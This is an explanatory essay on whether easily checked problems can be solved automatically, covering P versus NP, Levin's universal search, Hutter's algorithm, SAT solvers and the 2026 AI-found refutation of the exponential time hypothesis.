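# If solutions are easy to check, can finding them be automated, and would that end human problem-solving?

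## Checking a solution and finding one

Many problems have solutions that seem much easier to check than to find. The P versus NP problem is whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, even if nobody has discovered how yet. Kurt Gödel raised nearly the same question in a letter in the 1950s, and computer scientists gave it its present form in the early 1970s. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million-dollar prize for an answer, but the problem is still open. Outside mathematics, people often interpret it more loosely as the question of whether machines can take over the work of discovery.

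Checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. Suppose eight crates weigh 13, 21, 29, 37, 46, 58, 71 and 85 kilograms, and we need a selection that weighs exactly 180. If someone proposes 37, 58 and 85, we can check the answer by adding the three numbers. Without a proposal, we have to search. Each crate is either in or out, so there are 2^8 = 256 selections, which a person could try in an afternoon. With a hundred crates, checking a proposal still takes only one addition, though a longer one, but the number of selections rises to 2^100, about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer that tried a trillion selections every second would need about 40 billion years to try them all, roughly three times the age of the universe.

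A much faster method splits the hundred crates into two groups of fifty, each with 2^50 possible totals, or about 10^15. It lists and sorts the totals for each group, then goes through the two lists from opposite ends, looking for one number from each that together make the target. At a trillion steps a second, that final pass takes about twenty minutes, though the sorting takes longer and the lists would fill a great many disks. With two hundred crates, the pass would take about 40 billion years. Computer scientists call this puzzle subset sum, and the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), says the best algorithms for it take roughly 2^(n/2) steps for n numbers. The puzzle is this hard only if the weights are long numbers, of thirty digits or so. If every crate weighs a whole number of kilograms below 100, a hundred of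 them cannot total more than 10,000, so a program can just keep a list of the reachable totals as it adds crates one at a time.

### P, NP and the problems that stand for all the rest

Formally, "quick" usually means polynomial time, which means that the running time stays below some fixed power of the input's length. The mathematician Kit Yates illustrates this with jigsaws in *On the Mathematical Problem of Human Creativity* (2020). A method that takes n² seconds for n pieces finishes a hundred-piece puzzle in 10,000 seconds, or under three hours, while one that takes 2^n seconds needs 2^100 seconds. Polynomial time is only a crude measure of speed, since n^50 is also polynomial and no computer could finish that many steps for any but the smallest inputs.

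P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. For the crates, the question is whether some selection weighs 180, and the evidence is such a selection. A "no" answer need not have short evidence. Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore the evidence and solve the problem directly. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem in NP is also in P.

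A fast program that only answers yes or no can be used to find a solution. Suppose someone loading a van needs a selection of crates with the right total weight, and the program checks whether a given set of crates contains one. The loader sets one crate aside and runs the program on the rest. If the rest still contain a suitable selection, that crate stays out; otherwise it goes back. After every crate has been tested once, the remaining crates are the solution.

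A reduction is a fast translation of one problem into another, so that solving the second solves the first. The eight crates weigh 360 kilograms together, so finding a selection that weighs exactly 180 is the same as fitting all eight into two vans that can each carry 180. Other targets require one extra crate. If the target is 150 kilograms, we add a 60-kilogram crate and use vans that can each carry 210. If everything fits, both vans are full, and the one with the extra crate holds 150 kilograms of the original crates. A fast method for loading vans therefore gives us a fast method for subset sum.

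Those two puzzles are closely related. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook, Leonid Levin and Richard Karp found that some problems in NP are ones to which every other problem in NP can be reduced, however different they look. Such problems are called NP-complete, and subset sum is one. In *Knowledge, Creativity and P versus NP*, Wigderson (2009) uses the example of fitting suitcases into a car boot. A program translates Fermat's Last Theorem and the rules for checking a proof into a list of suitcase sizes and a boot. If a fast packing algorithm exists, it finds an arrangement, and a second translation turns that arrangement back into a proof. Wigderson writes that if no packing exists, the claim is false, but strictly it would only follow that the claim has no proof of the length chosen at the start. With that correction, a fast packing algorithm would give a fast way to solve every problem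 in NP.

NP stands for nondeterministic polynomial time, after an imaginary machine that guesses the evidence and then checks it. Many NP problems are trivial, such as Wigderson's example of adding two integers. Popular accounts tend to get both the name and the difficulty wrong. Yates, for instance, suggests that NP might as well stand for "Not Practical".

The other mistake is to infer a problem's difficulty from its number of candidate solutions, as a reader might from the 40 billion years above. Yates's own example of sorting a record collection shows why. Thirty records have about 2.65 × 10^32 possible orders, yet bubble sort, which passes along the shelf swapping any two neighbours in the wrong order, finishes after some hundreds of comparisons. It works because a shelf with no neighbours out of order is sorted, so swapping neighbours is enough to sort the whole shelf. Thirty delivery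 stops have exactly as many orders, but nobody knows a comparably fast way to find the shortest route. Easy checking doesn't explain the difficulty either. In a 2008 reply to the mathematician Doron Zeilberger, *Scott Aaronson's Feedback on Doron Zeilberger's Opinion 76, Dated Jan. 11, 2008*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson pointed out that easy checking helps explain why P versus NP is so hard to settle. If checking took exponential time, it would be trivial to prove that no fast search exists.

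### The argument from easy checking

The case that easy checking spells the end of human problem-solving runs roughly like this:

1. For every problem in NP, a program can quickly check a proposed solution.
2. If P = NP, a program can quickly find one as well.
3. Most of what people call creative work has a check of this kind.
4. So a program could do most creative work.
5. So human problem-solving comes to an end.

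By definition, solutions to NP problems can be checked quickly, and it is a theorem that if P = NP, they can also be found quickly. Whether P equals NP is an open question, though most researchers conjecture that it does not. The claim about creative work is a judgment about what scientists, engineers and artists do. The claim that people would then stop solving problems, or would have no reason to continue, is a value judgment, and no theorem bears on it directly.

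Even a proof that P equals NP might not give anyone a usable algorithm. Donald Knuth, replying to a poll of the field, complained that P versus NP concerns only whether a fast algorithm exists, not whether anyone knows it. In his example from graph theory, mathematicians have proved that a polynomial-time membership test exists for any family of networks closed under deleting and merging connections, but people can write down the test for only a few of these families. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow ever to use. He adds that machines could also do fine on the problems people care about even if P ≠ NP.

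So people use one name for three different claims. The first is mathematical, that P = NP. The second is practical, that machines will solve problems well enough to replace people, and it could be true even if P ≠ NP. The third is that human problem-solving would then become pointless, which someone could deny while accepting the other two.

### Would people know a solution if they saw one?

The argument depends mostly on the premise about creative work, and Wigderson gives the fullest defence of it. He treats P versus NP as the mathematical form of the question "Can creativity be automated?" He argues that for many of the questions people seriously study, they expect to be able to recognise a solution efficiently once they have one.

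In mathematics, it is hard to dispute that solutions are easy to check. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was about 200 pages long, and other mathematicians verified it within a couple of years. Wigderson guessed that a fully formal version might take 20,000 pages and that a simple program could check those in a second. The claim is almost as hard to dispute in engineering. A phone's weight, price and battery life can be measured, and a firm with no efficient way to test its designs would never know when it had finished.

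Wigderson grants that science has no final check, since a theory is only as good as the observations so far. He still expects that scientists could specify the kind of model they want (concise, algorithmic, consistent with the data) and have a program test candidates against it. His main example is the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, where protons collide billions of times a second and fewer than one collision in a million holds anything new. Programs have to decide immediately which records to keep, and Wigderson describes them as an efficient recognition device for new knowledge. That seems generous, because the programs select collisions by criteria that physicists wrote beforehand, based on their existing theories. It is much less clear that anyone could write criteria in advance for recognising that a new theory is the right one.

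The thesis is less convincing for economics and politics. Wigderson observes that governments setting interest rates, or players choosing a chess move, must have some efficient criterion for preferring one action to another, because they do decide. But using a criterion to choose a move doesn't verify that the move is right, and nobody knows of any short evidence that would confirm a chess move as the best one available. For art, he admits to "pushing our luck a bit" in suggesting that the satisfaction of hearing a sonata may be the successful end of some private and efficient evaluation. Even if he is right, a fast algorithm for NP would need that evaluation as a program, and it exists only in the listener's head.

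Wigderson recognises this, and makes all his consequences conditional on someone first formalising the check. He believes that in a great many cases people have not done so only because they lacked a motive. If he is right, his picture of P = NP is compelling. A short program would take any mathematical statement and a page limit and quickly produce a proof within that limit, if one exists. Other programs would turn engineering constraints into designs, and data into theories. The picture is less impressive if working out what to ask for is most of the creative work, since P = NP would not help with that.

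Yates's popular version drops most of the conditions. He lists evolution, general relativity and Newton's laws of motion alongside Wiles's proof as achievements that a robot might reproduce and supersede, and describes P versus NP as "the battle to discover whether human creativity can be automated". But his reason, that computers would find formal proofs of anything provable, applies only to Wiles's proof. Even that claim holds only for proofs of manageable length.

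The best-known line on the subject is older and comes from *Reasons to believe* (2006), Aaronson's list of ten reasons to disbelieve P = NP. If P = NP, Aaronson wrote, there would be "no special value in 'creative leaps'", "everyone who could appreciate a symphony would be Mozart", and everyone who could follow a proof step by step would be Gauss. When a reader asked whether finding a cluster of mutual friends in a network was as rich as creativity in general, Aaronson answered that it was as rich as any creativity whose results a computer can rapidly check, but conceded that Mozart was "a tougher sell" than Gauss. He also asked why, if solving were that easy, the ability had not already evolved. This argument is suggestive at most, because evolution did not produce long division, and a fast algorithm for NP might be far more intricate. Aaronson later withdrew the list and replaced it with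 a more sober one, saying that he had tried too hard to be eloquent.

### Why most experts expect P ≠ NP

William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has polled the field three times. In the results he published in 2002, 61 of 100 respondents thought P ≠ NP. In 2012, 126 of 152 did. In the latest poll, which appeared in Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* (2019), 109 of 124 did, or 88%. Among respondents Gasarch knew had thought seriously about the problem, the figure was 99%.

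Most of the rise from 61% to 88% probably comes from the loss of undecided respondents rather than growing conviction. In 2002, 22 people said they didn't know. The 2019 questionnaire offered only "yes" and "no", and Gasarch wondered whether this had kept people from giving other answers. Among those who took a side, the share for P ≠ NP stayed roughly flat, at 87% in 2002, 91% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. Gasarch counts Knuth among the serious people who think P = NP.

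The simplest reason for the majority view is that nobody has found a fast method for solving any NP-complete problem. Thousands of these problems have turned up in scheduling, chip design, biology and elsewhere, and companies have paid clever people for decades to solve them quickly. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all. As Wigderson puts it, all these people were trying, without knowing it, to prove P = NP.

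Aaronson's *The Scientific Case for P≠NP* (2014), which replaced the 2006 list, gives a subtler reason: the hypothesis has survived tests it had no reason to survive if it were false. Suppose the task is to cover n items with as few as possible of some given, overlapping sets. A fast greedy method, which always takes the set that covers the most items still uncovered, never uses more than about ln(n) times the minimum number of sets. Other researchers, using entirely different techniques, proved that guaranteeing a factor even slightly below ln(n) is as hard as solving NP-complete problems, so a fast method for it would give P = NP. The two results meet at ln(n), and if either had reached a little further, they would have overlapped and P would equal NP. Aaronson reports that this happens again and again, as though an "invisible electric fence" ran between the easy problems and the NP-complete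 ones.

As part of that case, Aaronson also cited coincidences in running times, which suggested to him that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, needs fully exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it does not, with an algorithm that is faster than exponential but still far from polynomial. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports that he lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after that proof, then raised it to 96% when AI systems proved a related algebraic conjecture in November.

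Two other standard conjectures about the hardness of particular problems were disproved in the same month. Gasarch had just co-written a textbook on the subject, and three of its chapters were obsolete by the time he and Fortnow announced it on their blog, Computational Complexity, in *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book that is a sequel* (2026). This should lower trust in the argument that many people have tried and failed, because that argument was also a main support for the disproved conjectures. But in notes from two years earlier, Gasarch gave a further argument that applied only to P ≠ NP, which is that a fast algorithm for any one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. He found this more compelling than the record of failure, though he says it isn't a proof. A small cut in confidence, like Aaronson's, seems about right.

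### Brains face the same limits

Wigderson concludes that if the majority is right and no efficient procedure can solve all of NP, scientists, engineers and mathematicians needn't look for new jobs, because progress will still depend on creative ideas. This inference is weak given his own account of the brain. He says all the evidence indicates that the brain is an efficient computational device, governed by physics like everything else. If so, brains can't solve all of NP either. A person given two hundred crates with thirty-digit weights has no advantage over a computer, and in practice would do much worse.

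Wigderson goes further and says that any problem a brain has solved was, by definition, efficiently solvable. That may be true in the everyday sense of "problem", but in the technical sense a problem is an infinite family of cases, and solving one of them shows nothing about the others. For example, proving one theorem did not give Wiles a method for finding every 200-page proof.

In *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson asks how people manage to do mathematics if finding proofs is so hard in general. He calls it hit-or-miss. People have useful heuristics, methods that often work but guarantee nothing, from evolution and from a few thousand years of mathematical ideas. He thinks it is probably more important that mathematicians ask questions that arise within some explanatory framework, rather than arbitrary ones. For reasons he finds mysterious, those tend to be questions they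 can answer.

Machines can also use heuristics and work on questions that people have already picked out as promising. P ≠ NP would only rule out a method that is fast on every case, including the worst, and people have never had one. It would not settle how machines and people compare on the cases that come up in practice. Lloyd Trefethen, a numerical analyst at Harvard, notes in *Reflections on the Millennium Problems* (2026) that computers have become about a million times faster since the 1970s, which should have left problems with only exponential algorithms hopelessly far behind the rest. Some are as hard as expected, but others have turned out to be surprisingly manageable. Fortnow, who has no doubt that P ≠ NP, wrote on Computational Complexity in November 2026 that, apart from codebreaking, the field is running out of real-world problems for which anyone would still need P = NP.

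## Levin's universal search: a general solver that already exists

A general solver is a single program that takes a checker for any problem and finds a solution that passes, whenever one exists. Leonid Levin described such a program in 1973 in *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, the two-page paper that also contained his discovery of NP-completeness. His second theorem is that for any problem with a fast checker, some algorithm finds solutions as quickly as any algorithm can, up to a constant factor and an added term polynomial in the input's length.

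Levin gave no proof. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Levin Translation* (2024) that Russian papers of the time famously had none, and Richard Lipton reports in *Levin’s Great Discoveries* (2011) that Vladimir Sazonov eventually worked out a proof of Levin's theorem. Levin recalls in *Hardness of Search Problems* that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, whose ideas he was building on, found the theorem too abstract and straightforward to publish, and agreed to support the paper only if Levin added the results on NP-completeness, which Levin had thought too narrow.

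### How the search works

Every program is a string of bits, so a computer can list all possible programs in order of length. Universal search runs all of them at once on the same problem and gives a program of L bits about 2^-L of the time. A 10-bit program gets about one step in a thousand, and a 20-bit program about one in a million. No program can be the beginning of another, which keeps the shares from adding up to more than the whole. Whenever a program produces an output, the checker tests it, and the search stops at the first output that passes.

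An ordinary computer can do this by having the programs take turns. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a version that works in rounds. In round i, the search runs each program shorter than i bits from its first step, for 2^(i−L) steps, where L is the program's length in bits. In round 20, for example, a 10-bit program gets 1,024 steps and a 19-bit program gets two. In the next round, these step limits double and the 20-bit programs join in. A program stuck in an endless loop can't hold up the others, because it stops when it reaches its step limit.

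Suppose we give the search a hundred crates, a target weight, and a checker that adds up the weights of any selection. Almost all the programs it runs crash, loop or print nonsense. Some print one particular selection, and because every selection has such a program, the search already includes trying them all. Others use a method, such as splitting the crates into two groups. The search works without any information about which programs are good, and a program that gets the right answer by luck is as useful as one that is always right.

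In effect, the search goes through candidate solutions in order of how hard they are to generate. Levin measures this difficulty by the length of the program that produces a solution plus the logarithm of the program's running time. As he points out in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, based on a 2021 talk, this differs from going through candidates in order of length. A short proof may come up very late if no short, fast program produces it.

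### Why it keeps up with the best program

Suppose a program of L bits finds a solution and the checker confirms it in a total of T steps. The search gives that program about one of every 2^L steps, so the program finishes by the time the whole search has taken about 2^L × T steps. Working in rounds multiplies this total by at most four. If another program finds a solution sooner, the search stops sooner. The factor 2^L depends on the program's length and is the same for ten crates as for ten million, which is why Levin could call the search optimal up to a constant.

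P versus NP, a question about every possible algorithm, is equivalent to a question about the running time of universal search, a single program that a student could write in an afternoon. If P = NP, then some program finds suitable selections of crates in polynomial time. That program has a fixed length, so universal search also takes polynomial time on every set of crates that has a solution, even if nobody ever finds out what the fast program is. Aaronson (2017) mentions this in *P ?= NP* as an amusing side note. Conversely, if universal search takes polynomial time on every solvable set, we could run it for that long and answer "no" if it has found nothing, so P = NP.

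If a set of crates has no solution, the search never stops. To know when to stop it, we would need a limit on both the length and the running time of the unknown fast program.

### What a thousand bits cost

A thousand bits is 125 characters of text, which would be very short for a useful program. But 2^1000 is about 10^301, so a computer running a trillion steps a second might take 3 × 10^281 years to reach that program, even if the program needed only one step. A hundred-bit program might take 40 billion years, the same as trying every selection of a hundred crates.

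The constant also outweighs the gain from a better method unless the puzzle is very large. If a 1,000-bit program could solve the crate puzzle in n² steps, that would prove P = NP, and universal search would be guaranteed to finish within about 2^1000 × n² steps. Splitting the crates into two groups takes about 2^(n/2) steps, so the guarantee is worse until there are more than about 2,040 crates, when both figures are above 10^307.

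A general solver has existed since 1973, and it has not replaced human problem-solvers. If P = NP, it runs in polynomial time, at least on problems that have solutions. Anyone who thinks a general solver would end human problem-solving must therefore mean one with a constant factor small enough for practical use, which a proof of polynomial running time does not guarantee.

People reduce the constant factor by using what they already know about the program. Each correct bit they supply halves the work, so a programmer who can supply the first 980 bits of the 1,000-bit program leaves only 20 to search for, and the factor falls from 10^301 to about a million. AI systems that write programs save time in a similar way, by trying likely programs first.

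Levin doubts that the constants have to be enormous. He argues that human brains evolved for "jumping in trees", yet people prove Fermat's Last Theorem, so they must have some quite efficient and quite universal way of guessing built in. Since every wasted bit doubles the search time, such guessing would require an internal language in which useful ideas are very short. Levin suspects that people have one because they mostly agree about what is neat and what is cumbersome, though he admits this is only a feeling. Formally, he asks whether an NP-complete search problem has an algorithm that no other algorithm can beat by a factor of ten, even on some infinite subset of the inputs.

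That question is good, but the argument from brains seems weak to me as stated, because a mathematician working on Fermat's Last Theorem starts from centuries of other people's results.

 In terms of universal search, most of the program is already written before the search begins.

### Hutter's factor of five

In 2002 Marcus Hutter, then at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, found a way to replace the factor 2^L with 5. Take any precisely specified problem, and any program that provably solves it within a time bound t(x) on input x. Hutter's algorithm solves the same problem in at most

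5 × t(x) + d × (the time needed to compute t(x)) + c

steps, where c and d depend on the program but not on the input. The problem doesn't even need a fast checker. If some undiscovered method multiplies n-by-n matrices in about n² log n steps, and a proof of this exists, Hutter's algorithm already takes only about five times as long on large enough matrices.

It runs three processes side by side. The first gets a tenth of the time and writes out all possible formal proofs, shortest first. Whenever a proof shows that some program meets the specification within some time bound, the process adds that program to a list. The second, with another tenth, computes each listed program's time bound for the given input and picks the program with the lowest. The third runs the currently selected program for one step, then two, then four and so on, switching whenever the second process finds a better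 one. The doubling can multiply the running time by up to four, and since this process gets only 80% of the time, the overall factor is 4 / 0.8 = 5.

The huge number is now in c, which grows as 2 to the power of the proof's length. If the proof takes 10,000 bits, less than a page of text, c is more than 10^3000 steps. The algorithm would have to run these steps only once, because it can store the proofs it finds and use them on later inputs. But d is also above 10^302 for a 1,000-bit program, and it applies again to every new input. Hutter calls the bounds "tremendous" and suggests reading the paper as a warning about the standard notation for running times, which treats 10^42 as just another constant.

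Hutter requires a proof to get around a result by Manuel Blum, who showed that some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them there is another that is much faster on large inputs. Hutter's algorithm ignores programs that nobody could prove correct. He considers this a mild restriction for well-specified problems, since people usually prove that their algorithms work. But it rules out heuristics with no guarantee, which Levin's search can use because it checks each answer separately. Hutter's own algorithm would also be excluded, because a proof of its correctness inside the formal system would prove that the system is consistent, which Gödel showed to be impossible. Hutter says the theorem "does not help at all" with poorly specified problems.

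### Existing, known and usable

People know the universal search algorithm but will never be able to run it. Knuth's complaint was about an earlier obstacle, that an algorithm can exist without anyone knowing it. In InformIT's *Twenty Questions for Donald Knuth*, he predicts that a proof of P = NP would almost surely be non-constructive, leaving the fast algorithm unknown. He doubts that anyone will ever know even an upper bound on the exponent in its running time.

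One of Knuth's examples is Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. John Nash proved that the first player can always force a win. A game of Hex can't end in a draw, so if the first player had no winning strategy, the second would have one. The first player could then make any opening move and follow that strategy as if playing second, since an extra piece never hurts. But both players can't have a winning strategy, so the first player must have one. The proof works for a board of any size but doesn't show which moves to make, and Knuth can't believe that anyone will ever know a winning strategy for a 100-by-100 board.

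Knuth's reason for thinking that P = NP is less persuasive. If the exponent in the running time may be any finite number, there are so many algorithms to consider that he finds it hard to believe all of them fail. But all of them do fail at chess generalised to boards of any size, which provably takes exponential time. Aaronson wonders whether Knuth has a positive reason for his view or just thinks it would be cool if it were true. He adds that non-constructive proofs of this kind have come up only a few times in the history of computer science.

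Levin's search also complicates Knuth's distinction between known and unknown algorithms. If someone gave a non-constructive proof of P = NP, universal search would already be a known algorithm that finds solutions in polynomial time. People would still not know its exponent or constant, or when to give up on a problem without a solution. Knuth would be right that the proof was no practical help, but the reason would be that the known algorithm was unusable.

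A huge exponent can make an algorithm as impractical as a huge constant does. Aaronson compares an algorithm that takes n^1000 steps with one that takes 1.0000001^n. The first is polynomial, but it needs about 10^301 steps when n is 2. The second is exponential, but its formula gives only about 1.1 when n is 1,000,000, and it stays below the first until n is around 260 billion. The exponential algorithm is therefore faster for any input that anyone is likely to have, even though the formal classification treats the polynomial one as efficient. In *Make A Trillion Dollars* (2021), Lipton similarly argues that a proof of P = NP would win a million dollars, but a method that worked at realistic sizes, even on only some of the cases, could be worth a trillion.

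Less extreme versions of this problem are common. Knuth complains that most current research on algorithms concerns methods that help only when the input size n "exceeds the size of the universe". He once programmed four methods for finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points. The one he expected to be fastest looked at much of the data only half as often as the others, but it was two to three times slower than a much older method, mainly because of a large constant.

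### Do such algorithms get better?

Aaronson responds that slow polynomial algorithms tend to improve. When the first polynomial algorithm for a problem takes n^6 or n^10 steps, later work often lowers the exponent, or the algorithm turns out to be much faster in practice than anyone can prove. He cites linear programming (finding the best mix of quantities under linear constraints), primality testing, and Markov chain Monte Carlo, which makes estimates using random walks. If somebody proved P = NP with an n^1000 algorithm, people would have a massive incentive to look for a better one.

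Random walks are his best example. The first random-walk method for estimating the volume of an n-dimensional shape took about n^23 steps, and within fifteen years researchers had cut this to about n^4. His other two examples are less convincing, because usable methods existed before the polynomial ones. Engineers had solved linear programs with the simplex method for some thirty years before anyone found a polynomial algorithm, although later polynomial algorithms became competitive with it. People who need large primes still mostly use randomised tests that are older than the first deterministic polynomial test.

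Even a low exponent hasn't always helped. Knuth's graph tests take only about n³ steps, but each needs a list of forbidden graphs that is usually unknown and may be astronomically long.

So far, there is little reason to expect universal search itself to become practical. The factor 2^L comes from not knowing which program to run, so reducing it requires information about that program. Hutter reports that researchers have used Levin's search successfully on some difficult machine-learning problems, "when handled with care". He also suggests that better theorem provers might bring his own algorithm closer to practical use, though possibly only for restricted classes of problems.

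## Satisfiability: hard in theory, often solved in practice

Universal search runs the checker on one output after another, without using failures to guide later attempts. A program that can examine how the checker works has more information to guide its search. Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. A computer can rewrite any checker as such a formula, and programs called SAT solvers often find solutions even when there are far too many combinations to try them all.

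### Turning a checker into a formula

Suppose three crates weigh 1, 2 and 3 kilograms and the target is 3. Let a, b and c be true if the 1-, 2- and 3-kilogram crates are in the selection. In binary, the weights are 01, 10 and 11, and the target is 11. A checker adds the weights column by column. Only the first and third crates have a 1 in the right-hand column, where the total also needs a 1, so exactly one of a and c must be true. That leaves nothing to carry. In the left-hand column, the same reasoning means that exactly one of b and c must be true. The whole check is therefore

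(a or c) and (not a or not c) and (b or c) and (not b or not c).

Two assignments make this true, one with a and b true and c false, and the other with only c true. Each bracket is a clause, a list of alternatives at least one of which must be true.

Larger sums involve carrying, so the formula needs extra variables for the intermediate results. Three clauses are enough to make a variable z equal to "x or y": (not x or z), (not y or z) and (x or y or not z). "And" works similarly, and a computer's arithmetic consists of such operations. Grigori Tseitin published this encoding in 1968.

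The Cook–Levin theorem extends this to every checker. The proof uses a table whose first row is the computer's memory at the start and whose later rows each show the memory one step later. A checker that runs for T steps can use only about T memory cells, so the table has about T² entries. On a simple enough machine, each entry depends on a few entries in the row above, so a fixed number of clauses can express the rule for each entry. Other clauses fill in the given problem in the first row, leave the space for the proposed solution open, and require the last row to contain "correct". Any assignment that makes the formula true contains a solution, along with a full record of the checker accepting it.

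If T is polynomial in the length of the problem, so is T². A fast method for SAT would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP, which makes SAT NP-complete. SAT is still NP-complete if no clause has more than three alternatives, a version called 3-SAT. A clause with four, such as (p or q or r or s), can be split into (p or q or z) and (not z or r or s), where z is a new variable.

### From yes or no to a solution

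We can use a yes-or-no program for SAT to find a solution by fixing one variable at a time, just as the loader earlier found a selection of crates by setting them aside one at a time. In the formula above, we first set a to true. The remaining clauses are (not c), (b or c) and (not b or not c). The program returns yes, meaning that they have a solution, so a stays true. It also returns yes when we set b to true. It returns no when we set c to true, so c is false, and the solution is the 1- and 2-kilogram crates. A formula with n variables needs at most n + 1 calls to the program, including one at the start to check whether a solution exists.

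This works for every NP problem, because putting a value into a formula gives a smaller formula. If the formula was built from a proof checker, the values that satisfy it encode a proof.

### How a solver learns from a mistake

Nobody has a fast yes-or-no program for SAT, so actual solvers have to guess. Port, in *OpenAI tehisaru kummutas eksponentsiaalse aja hüpoteesi*, compares the problem to drawing up a party guest list when the guests have demands about one another. With 266 possible guests, there are more lists than atoms in the known universe. Suppose there are only five, with these conditions:

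1. If Cleo comes, Dan comes.
2. If Ann and Dan both come, Eve comes.
3. Dan and Eve can't both come.
4. At least one of Cleo and Eve comes.
5. At least one of Bob and Dan comes.

Each condition is one clause. The second, for example, is (not Ann or not Dan or Eve).

The solver guesses that Ann comes, then that Bob comes. Neither guess forces anything. It then guesses that Cleo comes. Condition 1 now forces Dan to come, and condition 2 forces Eve to come because Ann and Dan are both there. But that breaks condition 3. Working out forced values like this is called propagation, and the result here is a conflict.

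A modern solver works out what caused the conflict before undoing any guesses, while a simpler program would undo only the last one. Dan and Eve can't both come, and Eve had to come only because Ann and Dan did. So conditions 2 and 3 together imply that Ann and Dan can't both come, and the solver adds this as a sixth condition. Bob had nothing to do with the conflict, so the solver undoes its guesses about Cleo and Bob and returns to its first guess, that Ann is coming. The new condition then means Dan can't come. Then Cleo can't come either, Eve must, and so must Bob. Ann, Bob and Eve satisfy every condition.

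The new clause rules out a quarter of all guest lists, whether there are five guests or 266. João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced this kind of learning in a solver called GRASP in 1996. Later solvers also tend to guess values for variables involved in recent conflicts, and they restart often while keeping the clauses they have learned. If a solver reaches a conflict that doesn't depend on any guess, the formula has no solution. The learned clauses, in order, then form a proof that another program can check.

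### Millions of variables, or a few hundred

Engineers use solvers to find out whether two chip designs can behave differently, or whether a program can reach a forbidden state. Solvers can handle many of the resulting formulas even when they have millions of variables. In 2022 Neha Rungta of Amazon Web Services reported that the company was running about a billion queries a day on closely related solvers to check rules about who can access what.

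Solvers succeed partly because people designed the systems behind these formulas, so a few choices often determine the rest. In 2003 Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman studied a planning formula with nearly 7,000 variables. They found that once a dozen of them had the right values, simple propagation could set the others. A dozen variables have only 4,096 combinations. This doesn't fully explain why solvers succeed, since they still have to find the right dozen, and nobody has a theory that reliably predicts which formulas will be easy.

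Some much smaller formulas are very hard. One example encodes the problem of fitting 21 pigeons into 20 holes with no sharing. It has only 420 variables, one for each pigeon and hole, and it clearly has no solution because there are more pigeons than holes. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that even the shortest refutation built by combining clauses in the way described above becomes exponentially long as the number of pigeons grows. Solvers with special rules for counting or symmetry avoid this problem. Random 3-SAT formulas with about 4.26 clauses per variable have no such pattern to exploit, and they can be extremely difficult with only several hundred variables. According to course notes from MIT CSAIL, solvers are often very efficient in practice, but some practical formulas still take them exponential time.

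A famous result shows how powerful solvers are and how long a proof that no solution exists can be. Whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 form a Pythagorean triple because 3² + 4² = 5². Ronald Graham had offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. The problem can be written as a formula with one variable per number, true if the number is red, and two clauses per triple, one ruling out all red and the other all blue. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to show that such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824, but not up to 7,825.

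The larger formula has only about 19,000 clauses, but there are more than 10^2355 ways to colour the numbers. The researchers split the problem into many smaller cases, and 800 processor cores finished them in about two days. A laptop can check the colouring up to 7,824 in a moment. The proof that none exists up to 7,825 takes up almost 200 terabytes. A program has checked it, but no person could read it. The solver settled an open mathematical question without a polynomial algorithm for SAT, which is some evidence for the claim that, in practice, automated problem-solving does not require P = NP.

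### The exponential time hypothesis

Trying every assignment takes about 2^n steps for n variables, but a simple method does slightly better on 3-SAT. A clause with three variables rules out one of their eight combinations. If we try the other seven and repeat this with the remaining clauses, the search takes about 7^(n/3) steps, or 1.91^n. Researchers later reduced this to about 1.307^n with much cleverer methods. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no method can get the base of this exponential below some number greater than 1.

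This is the exponential time hypothesis, or ETH. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) states it precisely as the claim that there is a constant c > 0 such that no deterministic algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(cn) steps, even when that bound is multiplied by any polynomial in the formula's length. The same c has to work against every algorithm, so finding an algorithm that fast for each c, however small, would refute the hypothesis.

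The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, because it implies P ≠ NP but could be false even if P ≠ NP. Researchers have used ETH in hundreds of papers to argue that algorithms for other problems are close to the best possible.

On 16 October 2026 an OpenAI model found a proof that ETH is false, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, and the company verified it the next day in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October, and Anthropic published its own proof a few hours later. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both algorithms as

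2^O(n log log n / √log n),

where the O hides a constant factor in the exponent. The algorithms also count all the satisfying assignments, and they work for clauses of any fixed length, not just three. OpenAI's Lean proof has a slightly weaker bound than its paper, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes, but it is still enough to refute ETH.

Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, describes Anthropic's method, which turns the counting problem into an enormous sum over K tables, where every pair of tables shares a string of bits. Calculating the sum directly would require multiplying one entry from every table for each way of filling in the strings, then adding up the products. The algorithm avoids most of this work by rewriting the tests that keep the shared strings equal as a sum of simpler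 terms, some with minus signs. Each term can be calculated in an order that takes fewer steps. The algorithm then merges groups of tables and repeats the process.

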